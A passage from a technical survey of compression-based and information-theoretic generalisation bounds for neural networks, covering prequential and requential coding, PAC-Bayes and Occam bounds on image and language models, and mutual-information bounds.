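An obvious correction is to subtract the code length of the same labels under the final network. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference as the information the trained weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) still estimates a model's description length this way, as the area between the curve of code lengths and the final loss. In the toy example, the final learner gives each correct label a probability of 5/6, so encoding the eight labels with it takes 2.10 bits, which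 leaves 2.54 bits for the model.

Qiu and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic, because no message has that length. The whole prequential code encodes labels, and no 2.54-bit part of it would let a receiver rebuild the learner. The estimate may also be too high or too low, because it is the difference between two upper limits. The prequential length is an upper limit on the shortest description of the model and data together, and the final data cost is an upper limit on the shortest description of the data given the model.

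The toy example shows that the estimate can be too high. If the indoor labels are cat, truck, truck, cat and the outdoor labels follow the same pattern, encoding the eight labels takes 9.81 bits. The final learner predicts each label with probability 1/2, so encoding the labels with its predictions takes 8 bits, and the subtraction gives 1.81 bits for the model. But the learner made the same predictions before seeing any data, and the receiver needed no bits to make them. Similarly, switching lowers the estimate on CIFAR-10 by more than 10,000 bits even if the final network stays the same.

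### What the regret does bound

Yang and colleagues try to put the subtraction on a firm footing. They call the difference the *prequential regret*, $R=L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L$, where $\hat L$ is the cost of the training labels under the final network. Their theorem concerns the average of $R$ over random training sets, with pictures $X$, labels $Y$ and trained weights $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\ge\;I(W;Y\mid X)+\mathbb{E}\big[D(P\,\|\,P_{\text{preq}})\big].$$

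The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the labels, given the pictures. If training involves no randomness, this term equals the entropy of the weights given the pictures, which is the average length of the best possible code for them. The second term is how much longer the prequential code is, on average, than an ideal code for the labels, and it can't be negative. So the average regret is an upper limit on the average description length of the weights, under a code matched to the weights the algorithm tends to produce. Writing out that code would require knowing how the weights vary over all the labels that might have come up.

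The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the actual training labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer would. This observer knows the pictures, the final weights, the training algorithm and the source, and infers the labels from them. The proof starts from the regret, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the final network's probability for the labels to the prequential code's. Replacing the network's probability with the observer's cannot raise this ratio, and Bayes' rule then splits the logarithm of the new ratio into two parts whose averages are the theorem's two terms.

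Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its training set almost perfectly and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits or if the weights almost identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network. Many label sets probably don't lead to exactly the same weights, since a million 32-bit weights have far more possible settings than 50,000 labels do. This matters less when the training loss is close to zero, but then the theorem adds little. The regret is nearly the whole prequential length, and almost the same limit follows more simply from the fact that, under deterministic training, the weights can't have more entropy than the labels that determine them.

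For deterministic training, Yang and colleagues combine the theorem with the PAC-MDL bound to limit the number of test mistakes. The resulting limit is never informative. Their code depends on which pictures are in the training set, so the proof must also include a description of the split into training and test data. This pushes the threshold in the bound below one divided by the number of possible splits. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, its mistakes identify the split exactly. A random split matches those mistakes with probability one divided by the number of splits, which is above the threshold. The result therefore allows a test error of 100%, however small the regret, even if the network also makes training mistakes.

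The evidence for the regret as a measure of generalisation is then experimental. In 540 runs on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained residual networks, a standard design for images, each on a subset of 15,000 pictures. They used three network depths and varied the batch size, the random seed and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Among runs with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification error. The estimated information in the weights about the training set had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error. Those two figures come from an earlier study by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues with the same settings. An estimate that combined the weights with the hidden layers correlated much more strongly, at 0.84 and 0.72.

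Yang and colleagues trained another 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and again report correlations of at least 0.9. In three runs the regret was negative, so it could not be an upper limit on any description length. The networks in those runs were small, with heavy weight decay and training accuracy below 25%, and did not meet the theorem's condition.

Some of this agreement follows from how the regret is defined. Each block of labels is new to the network that encodes it, so the prequential length is a running total of losses on unseen data. The final network's code length for the labels is its training loss. Per example, the regret is therefore an average of earlier test losses minus the final training loss, which is very close to the definition of the gap in loss. It would track the gap well even if description length had nothing to do with generalisation.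 The regret is still useful for estimating the gap without setting data aside, but the correlations are weak evidence that short descriptions cause small gaps.

### Subtracting the test loss instead

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, change the second half of the subtraction. Their *excess description length* is the prequential length minus what the final network would need to encode the same number of new labels:

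$$\text{EDL}=L_{\text{preq}}-n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

The excess description length is meant to count only what the network has learned that carries over to new data, so memorised noise should not contribute. If coin tosses decide all eight labels in the toy example, the regret averages about 2.0 bits, while the excess description length averages −0.2 bits.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess description length is never negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Early stopping can ensure this condition, but training long past the best stopping point can violate it. They also argue that random labels give an average of zero regardless of the amount of training, but this holds only if the final network stays unsure about new examples. A network that has memorised random labels often makes confident predictions on new pictures, which raises its test loss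 above that of guessing and makes the excess description length negative.

The measure needs a test set, so it can't predict the generalisation gap from training data alone. Donoway and colleagues call one of their results a generalisation bound, but it concerns how much training improves the loss on new data, not the gap. They aim to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Teaching a new ability should take many more bits.

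### Requential coding

Prequential codes work poorly for language models, because much of any text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model needs bits to encode each new word, so the code keeps growing at a steady rate after the model has stopped learning. *Requential coding*, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids this by not transmitting the real training data. It describes a *student* network that learns from text it generates itself, and a *teacher* network chooses which samples the student trains on.

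The sender and receiver share the student's starting weights, its training rule, a random seed, the batch size and the number of steps. Only the sender has the teacher, which is usually a network of the same design in the course of training on real data. Each step goes as follows:

1. Both sides use the shared seed to define the same numbered list of candidate batches, drawn from the student's current distribution $P_t$.
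2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule which ensures that the chosen batch is distributed as if it came from the teacher's distribution $Q_t$. In the simplest version, she goes down the list and accepts each batch with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's.
3. She sends the number of the chosen batch.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both sides train the student on it.

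The receiver ends up with an exact copy of the student without ever having the teacher or the real data.

If the teacher gives a certain batch eight times the probability that the student does, the sender will typically have to look through about eight candidates to find it, and stating its number takes about three bits. Three is the logarithm of eight, and the average of this logarithm over the teacher's batches is the divergence of $Q_t$ from $P_t$. Writing $D_t$ for that divergence, Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected total length is at most

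$$\sum_t\big[D_t+2\log_2(1+D_t)+5.21\big].$$

With large batches, the extra terms are negligible. If the teacher and student agree completely, a step takes only a few bits to encode, however unpredictable the text is. The formula also does not include the number of weights. It limits the expected length, but Qiu and colleagues estimate that in a typical run the actual length would, with 99% probability, be within 1% of the expected length.

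The teacher has to stay close to the student so that each step adds few bits to the message, but far enough ahead for the student to learn from it. Qiu and colleagues use two refinements, neither of which requires sending anything extra. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it on real data, with the student paused, until it regains its previous loss. The retrained teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

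### Lengths and computing costs

Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 million weights on two text datasets and one image dataset, using two billion tokens (characters, word fragments or pixels) for each network. Requential coding used between ten and a hundred times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The requential code took less than four bits per weight in total, while the prequential code took more space than the raw 32-bit weights. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation, the requential code took about one bit per weight, and this figure fell as the models grew.

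Measuring the length takes fairly modest computation. Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, without sending anything. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory. If saved copies of the teacher already exist, the extra computation is about a third of a training run. Decoding would take about as long as training.

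To encode a message, the sender must search a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the divergence. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about 26,000 bits on average, so the sender would have to search about $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Smaller batches shorten the search but lengthen the message. The difficulty of the search doesn't matter for a generalisation bound, because the proof only requires that the code exists.

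The description length applies to the student, so a network trained in the usual way has to be copied into a student, and the copy may perform slightly differently. The length also counts everything the student has learned, including what it later forgot, so it can only grow during training.

### Error bounds from requential codes

Since the requential code is a valid code for a network, its length can go directly into an Occam-type bound. For language models, Qiu and colleagues use a version that allows for the dependence between successive tokens. Let $L$ be the description length, $D$ the number of real training tokens and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The bound depends on the complexity per token,

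$$C=\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(k/\delta)}{D},$$

where $k$ is the number of settings tried for one constant in the proof (1,000 here). Measuring loss in nats, units of about 1.44 bits, the expected loss is then at most

$$\text{training loss}+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,$$

where $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the student. It concerns new draws of each next token after the passages that occurred in training, which is narrower than performance on new documents.

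With 20 training tokens per weight, one bit per weight gives a $C$ of about 0.035, and four bits give about 0.14. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the term $C\ln V$ is then about 0.37 nats at one bit per weight and 1.5 nats at four. This difference is why the requential bounds are tighter than those from four-bit quantisation, which gave the previous best results, even though Qiu and colleagues assumed that quantisation caused no loss of accuracy.

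They also computed bounds for models that predict text one character at a time from an alphabet of 96. With two billion training characters, the upper bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, compared with a loss of 4.56 nats for uniform guessing. At 20 training characters per weight, the bound for the largest model was 0.26 nats above its training loss. The bits per weight fell as a power of model size in models of up to about a billion weights. If this trend continues in larger models, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero.

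When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens for many passes, the training loss kept falling, but the bound reached its lowest point after about one pass and then rose. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. Part of the rise is automatic, though, because the code gets longer with every training step, whether or not the student retains anything from that step. They also use the code's length to estimate epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure in data (explained in a later section).

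### Long codes and poor coders

All these code lengths are upper limits, so a long one may result from an inefficient coding method rather than a complex network. In Blier and Ollivier's figures, the description lengths of CIFAR-10 networks with about 93% accuracy range from 34,600 bits to over 428 million, even though the lower figure also includes the labels. The networks differ, but their accuracy gives no reason to expect a 12,000-fold difference in complexity.

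Different coders can rank networks in opposite orders. Codes that store weights get longer as networks get bigger, but Qiu and colleagues found that under requential coding, larger language models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. So did larger ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. This is consistent with larger models often generalising better, but it may also partly reflect the coder. Decoding a larger model takes more computation, and Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that smaller models would compress further if their coders used as much, for instance by having a larger model encode their training data.

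## What compression bounds have shown on real networks

To get a guarantee from a description length, someone must compute it for a trained network and put it into a bound. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first useful bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. Their network had about 470,000 weights and sorted MNIST digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they replaced each fixed weight with a range of random values and adjusted the ranges to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. Widening a range lowers the divergence from the prior, but widening it too far causes mistakes. The best compromise gave an upper limit of 16.1% on the randomised network's average error, compared with 50% for guessing. The randomised network's test error was about 3%.

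Zhou and colleagues wanted a method that did not retrain the network to suit the bound, so in 2018 they used standard compression software. They pruned LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, until only 1.5% of the weights remained, and rounded each of these to one of at most 16 values. They then added random noise to the remaining weights, too little to affect accuracy much. By the bits-back argument, the noise shortened the network's description from 8.1 to 6.23 kilobytes. This gave an upper limit of 46% on the error rate for the full ten-digit MNIST task.

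For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues chose MobileNet, which is small by design, and pruned two-thirds of its weights to reach an effective size of 350 kilobytes. The pruned network misclassified about 40% of validation images. The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Even this small margin depended on Catoni's version of the PAC-Bayes bound. With the simpler formula, the gap term at 350 kilobytes is about 88 percentage points, and adding the 35% training error pushes the limit above 100%. They estimated that a practically useful guarantee would require compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes.

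### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues made descriptions much shorter in 2022 by restricting training from the start. Their method goes as follows:

1. Fix random starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$. The decoder can contain both, so they add nothing to the description.
2. Set the network's weights to $\theta_0+Pw$ and train only $w$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is far smaller than the number of weights.
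3. Round each number in $w$ to one of a few shared levels, and keep training so that the numbers and the levels adapt to the rounding.
4. Encode the rounded numbers, with shorter codewords for the more common levels.

Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the numbers use eight levels, unevenly enough that each number takes 2.5 bits on average. Together they take 2,500 bits, and the list of levels and their frequencies takes about 210 more. The total is about a third of a kilobyte, whether the network has ten thousand weights or ten million. The method also searches for the best $d$ and number of levels, which adds a few bits.

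The table compares the upper limits on error, in per cent, from the two compression methods. All the limits hold with 95% confidence. FashionMNIST contains pictures of ten kinds of clothing. For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues started from a network already trained on a different dataset.

| Dataset | Guessing | 2018 method | 2022 method | 2022 method, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
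| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | – |

The best MNIST description took 0.38 kilobytes, and the ImageNet one took 46.3 kilobytes. Except on MNIST, the error bounds are far above the error rates of ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 networks in Blier and Ollivier's comparison were wrong about 7% of the time, and standard ImageNet networks are wrong on 12% to 30% of images. Starting from a pretrained network helps a good deal but, as with a prior chosen from part of the training data, the bound doesn't explain what the network had already learned.

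The way these error bounds change with the data is more informative than their values. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network compressed better and had the lower bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the spatial patterns that convolutions exploit, the convolutional network became much harder to compress and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network. When they shuffled the labels instead, the bound was 100% for both networks in every subspace they tried, because small subspaces could not fit the labels and large ones needed a description longer than the training data. The bound therefore differs between real and shuffled labels, as an explanation of generalisation requires.

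They also replaced stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a random sample of the data, with a method that uses the full dataset at every step. The limits were almost identical: 11.2% with the full dataset against 11.6% with random samples on MNIST, and 75.3% against 74.7% for one CIFAR-10 network. Many researchers think that the randomness of sampling steers networks towards solutions that generalise. It may still help accuracy, but these limits don't depend on it.

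The bounds give stronger guarantees for networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that a better coding method might reverse this trend, and requential coding has since done so for language models.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Sanae Lotfi and a partly different group published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2023. They combined random subspaces with low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes to each weight matrix to a few directions, and obtained bounds for models with up to 849 million weights. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that compression this severe could produce low-quality models.

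The compression had to be severe because the bound counted each document as one example. The words in a document depend on each other, so only whole documents can be treated as independent draws. In 2024 the group found a way to count tokens instead. For a hypothetical corpus of 8 million documents with 1,000 tokens each, this raises the count from 8 million to 8 billion.

Suppose the model has 100 million weights stored at four bits each, a description of 400 million bits. The bound needs a maximum loss, so mix the model's predictions with a 10% share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss on any token is then at most 13.1 nats. Ignoring the small confidence term, the gap term is

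$$13.1\times\sqrt{\frac{400{,}000{,}000\times\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

The gap term is about 55 nats per token if $n$ is the number of documents, which makes the bound useless because uniform guessing has a loss of only 10.8. If $n$ is the number of tokens, 8 billion, the term falls to 1.7 nats, because a thousand times as many examples makes it about 32 times smaller. Counting tokens would also allow a description a thousand times longer for the same guarantee, so the network needs much less compression.

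The proof has to deal with tokens that are not independent. It takes a model fixed before seeing the data and compares its loss on each token with its expected loss given all the preceding text. Given that text, the difference has mean zero, so the differences form a *martingale difference sequence*, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality applies. The proof then extends the result from one fixed model to all models in the same way as the Occam bound.

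A bound that counts documents limits the average loss on a new document. A bound that counts tokens gives a narrower guarantee, as the requential bounds do, covering only new draws of each next token after passages from the training data. Suppose the training data contain "the capital of Mongolia is", followed by "Ulaanbaatar". The token guarantee covers the model's loss if someone wrote the next word after that passage again. They would almost certainly write "Ulaanbaatar", so a model that had only memorised the word would do well. The guarantee does not cover a question about Mongolia phrased in a way that never occurred in training. The description length still limits how much a model can memorise overall, but low loss on redrawn tokens is weaker evidence of understanding new text than low loss on new documents.

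With this change, the 2024 work produced non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues refined the approach for compute-optimal models, whose training data grow in proportion to their size. Their bound depends on the number of weights per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and the accuracy lost in rounding the weights. As compute-optimal models grow, the first stays constant and the other two fall, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks. This offers a reason for larger models to generalise better, although the falls in variation and rounding loss are measured and remain unexplained. Requential codes have since tightened these bounds to within 0.26 nats of the training loss for the largest character-level model.

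### Which network the guarantee covers

None of these guarantees applies to an unmodified network produced by ordinary training. Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee covers a randomised network that they retrained to suit the bound, and Zhou and colleagues' covers a pruned and rounded network with noise in its weights. Lotfi and colleagues trained their 2022 networks inside a subspace, so the networks they certified never existed in uncompressed form. The 2024 language-model bounds come closest to practice because they cover a rounded version of the model, and many people run large models in rounded form.

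A guarantee for a compressed copy of a network can carry over to the original if the two rarely disagree. The original's error is at most the copy's error plus the share of new inputs on which they give different answers. Estimating that share requires new inputs but no labels. This is seldom worth doing for research datasets, where labelled test data already exist and give a much better estimate of the original's error.

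Than and Phan try to avoid the problem by bounding the error of unmodified networks. They divide the space of possible inputs into 200 regions, count the training pictures in each, and add a margin computed from those counts to the training error. For 30 standard ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights, they report limits on the error of between 40% and 56% with the simplest division. Using other data to divide the space gave lower figures.

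The method isn't a compression account, because it has no code for models and no divergence from a prior. It also doesn't seem to be valid. With the simplest division, the margin is 36.65 percentage points for every network, because it depends only on where the training pictures lie. The theorem allows any model that depends on the training data, such as a lookup table that labels every training picture correctly and every other picture wrongly. The table's training error is zero, so the theorem would limit its true error to about 37%, but its true error is close to 100%. The random-label experiment on ImageNet also contradicts the theorem. The network's training error was 4.8%, which would imply a limit of about 41%, but the true error on random labels from 1,000 categories can't be below 99.9%.

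The error appears to be in a step of the proof that treats the training examples as independent draws, even though they were used to choose the model. The Occam bound accounts for this choice with a term based on description length, but Than and Phan's proof has no equivalent term. Their limits also rank networks poorly, because each limit is the training error plus a constant, which gives the same order as training error alone. A vision transformer has the lowest limit, 40.1%, and a test error of 20.3%, while a RegNet model has a higher limit, 42.2%, but a test error of 11.8%.

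### Tight bounds and explanations

A theory of generalisation needs to do more than bound the error tightly, because a test set already does that. A test set of 10,000 images limits the true error to within about 1.5 percentage points of the observed error, much closer than any bound in this section, but it doesn't explain why the network does well. An explanation should identify some property of the network, the data or the training that changes when, and only when, generalisation changes.

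In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying the usual training settings one at a time, and checked whether over 40 proposed measures rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Several well-known measures based on the size of the weights failed, while some PAC-Bayes measures based on how far the weights can move without harming accuracy did comparatively well. Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that averaging over many experiments can hide failures. They argued that a measure should predict correctly in every setting, and found that none of the candidates did.

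In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) extend this criticism to the size and shape of a measure's changes; earlier comparisons often looked only at their direction. They call a measure *fragile* if small changes to training can alter it greatly while barely affecting the network's performance. They trained three architectures on two image datasets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Among runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, a standard PAC-Bayes measure typically differed by a factor of about 1.7. The path norm, which sums the products of weights along every path through the network, differed by a factor of about 2.9.

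The PAC-Bayes measure also had nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although these datasets are progressively harder to classify. The measure depends mainly on the total squared size of the weights, which reflects how long a description they need under a Gaussian prior. In networks with suitable normalisation layers, however, doubling all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that a specially chosen training schedule can therefore inflate the weights without limit while the network computes the same function at every step. When they ran such schedules, the measure grew by orders of magnitude but the test error hardly changed.

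However, a stable measure does not necessarily explain generalisation. The number of weights was perfectly stable in these tests, but the random-label experiment rules it out as an explanation.

### What makes the subspace bounds tight

Zhang and Louis also examined the kind of bound that Lotfi and colleagues introduced. Its two main parts are the training error of the compressed network and a complexity term based on the network's description length. Zhang and Louis computed each part for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with training sets of increasing size.

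The compressed network's training error was large, whereas an ordinary network usually fits its training data almost perfectly. The error also grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the test error. Zhang and Louis conclude that the large training error contributes more to the bound's tightness than the complexity term does, and that the bound arguably reflects the quality of the compression scheme rather than how the original network generalises.

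This is a serious objection to the title's claim that the bounds "can explain generalization". A network described in a few thousand bits can fit a small training set closely, but not a large one. As examples accumulate, the compressed network makes more training mistakes, and its training and test errors converge because it has no room to memorise. The Occam bound describes this situation correctly, but the puzzle is why networks that fit all their training data still generalise, and the compressed network no longer fits all of its data.

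The second finding is that the complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew, on both datasets. Zhang and Louis take this as evidence that the term misses how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. This criticism seems too strong, because they set the dimension of the subspace in advance, at 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The description length is roughly that dimension times the bits per number, so it could not change much. The original method searches for the best dimension for each problem, and its descriptions ranged from 0.38 kilobytes for MNIST to 46.3 kilobytes for ImageNet, although the architectures also differed. A fairer test would repeat the search at every training-set size.

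### A bound on functions

For comparison, Zhang and Louis use a bound that Louis and Guillermo Valle-Pérez published in 2020. It avoids describing weights altogether. Suppose someone sets the weights of an untrained network at random, and let $P(C)$ be the probability that the resulting function labels all $n$ training examples correctly. For tasks with two labels, the bound covers a function $h$ drawn at random from those that fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets and $1-\gamma$ over draws of $h$,

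$$-\ln\big(1-R(h)\big)\;<\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(C)}+\ln n+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}{n-1}.$$

For large $n$ the last three terms hardly matter. If $b = \log_2(1/P(C))/n$ is the number of bits per training label, the bound on error is about $1-2^{-b}$. Random labels need about one bit each, whatever the architecture, so the bound is about 50%, which is also the true error. If an architecture suits the data well enough that each label needs only 0.2 bits, the bound is about 13%.

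The total $\log_2(1/P(C))$ is the length of an exact Bayesian code for the training labels. Zhang and Louis approximate it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that matches the behaviour of infinitely wide networks before training. On two-label versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting bound ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. It also fell with the error as the training set grew, and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels.

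They also rearranged the pixels of MNIST pictures. In one test they applied the same rearrangement to every picture in the training and test sets, and in the other they rearranged the pixels in the two sets independently, which destroys the useful signal.

| Network and pictures | Test error | Function-space limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, same rearrangement | about 3% | 14.2% |
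| Fully connected, independent rearrangements | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, same rearrangement | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50, independent rearrangements | 44–46% | 50.4% |

Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. A ResNet relies on neighbouring pixels, so the rearrangement raises both its error and the function-space bound on that error. The bound therefore reflects how well the architecture matches the data.

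Some researchers hold that a measure should react to the optimiser, because optimisers influence which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree when the function changes, but object to measures that swing when the predictions and test error stay nearly the same. Others say that better versions of the measures already correct for irrelevant changes in scale. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested several such versions and still found reversals. They want authors to report these tests, not to abandon the measures.

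The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the Gaussian process may look stable only because it leaves out things that matter in practice. It ignores the optimiser and the learning rate, so changing them can't affect it. It also omits *feature learning*, in which finite networks build useful internal representations during training, and the guarantee applies to a randomly drawn function, not to the trained network. Zhang and Louis reasonably reply that the bound is a calibration tool and recommend repeating the tests wherever feature learning is important, but in doing so they concede much of the objection. The bound's success suggests that the architecture's initial biases account for a large part of generalisation on these simple image tasks, but it doesn't explain why trained networks often do better than their infinitely wide counterparts.

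### Why no bound is tight everywhere

In 2023, Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved limits on how tight bounds can be in the overparameterised setting, where the class of models is too rich for the available examples to determine which model is right. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Their first result is that no bound can be uniformly tight in this setting if it depends only on the training set and the trained model.

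To see why, suppose we randomly assign one of two true labels to each picture in a vast collection, then draw a small training set.

- One algorithm picks a labelling at random from all those that fit the training set. It makes no training mistakes, but its true error is close to 50%.
- Another algorithm happens to have the true labelling built in, and returns it. Its true error is zero.

In both cases the returned model is a random labelling that fits the training set, and each combination of training set and model has the same probability under both algorithms. Someone who sees only the training set and the model therefore can't tell which algorithm produced them. An upper limit on the error that is reliable for the first algorithm has to be near 50%, so it will usually be near 50% for the second as well, even though the second algorithm's true error is zero.

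The second result allows the bound to depend on the learning algorithm too. Gastpar and colleagues prove that even then, if an algorithm is accurate on certain sources, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on all sources. Intuitively, an algorithm that does well on some sources has biases that cause errors on others, and the training data may not reveal those errors.

Compression bounds are of the first type, since they use only the training error and the length of the returned model under a code fixed in advance. They can still be tight for particular data sources. In the construction, a code that gave the true labelling a short codeword would yield a tight bound for the second algorithm, but it would be useless for almost any other labelling. The theorems therefore don't rule out a tight bound for networks trained on photographs or English text, provided the code already gives short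 codewords to the functions that suit such data.

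## How information about the training set in the weights limits the gap

Mutual-information bounds, unlike compression bounds, take into account the learning algorithm and the distribution the data come from. They use the input–output mutual information $I(S;W)$, which measures how much information the returned weights $W$ carry about the training set $S$. An algorithm that ignores its data has $I(S;W)=0$ and, on average, no generalisation gap. The bounds allow a larger average gap as the weights depend more on the particular examples in the training set.

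### From independence to a bound

Daniel Russo and James Zou found the main inequality in 2016 while studying the bias that arises when analysts choose what to measure after looking at their data. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky applied it to learning algorithms in 2017. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) derives the inequality in much the same way as the PAC-Bayes bound. The gap $g(w,S)$ is the expected loss of weights $w$ on new data minus their average loss on the training set $S$.

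1. Take weights $W'$ that the algorithm learned from some other training set. For them $S$ is fresh data, so $g(W',S)$ is zero on average.
2. Assume that the loss of any fixed weights is *sub-Gaussian*, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with $\sigma=\tfrac12$. Averaging over $n$ independent examples then gives $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda g(W',S)}]\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n$ for every positive $\lambda$.
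3. Replace $W'$ with the weights $W$ learned from $S$ itself. By the divergence inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof, the average of $\lambda g(W,S)$ is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n$ plus the divergence between the two situations, which equals $I(S;W)$.
4. Divide by $\lambda$ and choose the value that makes the result smallest.

The outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(W,S)]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(S;W)}{n}},$$

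with the information in nats. For a classifier trained on 50,000 examples, 8,000 bits of information limit the average gap to 24 percentage points, almost the same as the Occam bound for an 8,000-bit description. Since $I(S;W)$ can't exceed the average description length under any fixed code, it gives at least as good a limit on the average gap as any such code.

The inequality also gives the minimum information about the training set that the weights must contain for a given average gap. An average gap of 90 points, like that of the Inception network with random labels, requires at least 117,000 bits, while the gap of 14.25 points with true labels requires at least 2,900. The actual amounts could be far larger.

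The guarantee covers only the average gap over training sets. An average gap of five points could come from a gap of 100 points on one training set in twenty and no gap on the other nineteen.

### The Gaussian mean

Estimating an average is simple enough that we can compare the bound with the true gap. Suppose each example is a point in $d$ dimensions whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with unknown means and the same variance $v$. The algorithm returns the average of its $n$ examples, and the loss is the squared distance from the returned point to an example.

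The expected loss on a new example is $vd(1+1/n)$, because the average misses the true mean slightly. On a training example it is $vd(1-1/n)$, because each example pulls the average towards itself. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{2vd}{n}.$$

The mutual information $I(S;W)$ between the training set $S$ and the weights $W$ is infinite for any deterministic algorithm with continuous data and weights. The weights are an exact function of the data, and a real number has infinitely many digits, all of which carry information about the examples. On a computer, finite precision makes the information finite, but with millions of weights it may still be far too large to give a useful bound on the generalisation gap.

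Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each coordinate of the returned point hides the later digits. The information becomes

$$I(S;W)=\frac d2\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{v}{n\tau^2}\Big).$$

With noise variance $\tau^2=v/n$, the weights contain about $0.35d$ nats of information about the training set, compared with an infinite amount without noise. Making the variance 10,000 times smaller raises the information only to $4.6d$ nats. The noise adds $d\tau^2$ to the loss on both training and new examples, so the gap is $2vd/n$ with or without it.

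Even with the noise, the bound is loose. For $\tau^2=v/n$ and large $n$, it is about $1.2\,vd/\sqrt n$, so it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, while the true gap shrinks as $1/n$. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 59 times the true gap.

### A pool of twice as many examples

In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou avoided the problem of infinite mutual information by instead measuring how well the weights identify which examples the algorithm trained on.

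1. Draw a pool of $2n$ examples and arrange them in $n$ pairs.
2. Flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The $n$ results form the *selector* $U$.
3. Train on the chosen examples.
4. Show an observer the whole pool and the final weights. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the weights then give about the selector, $I(W;U\mid\text{pool})$.

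For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{CMI}/n}$. The proof follows the same steps as before. The average gap equals the average loss on the unused member of each pair minus the average loss on the used one. If an independent selector replaces the real one, this difference averages zero, and the CMI limits how far the real selector can move it from zero.

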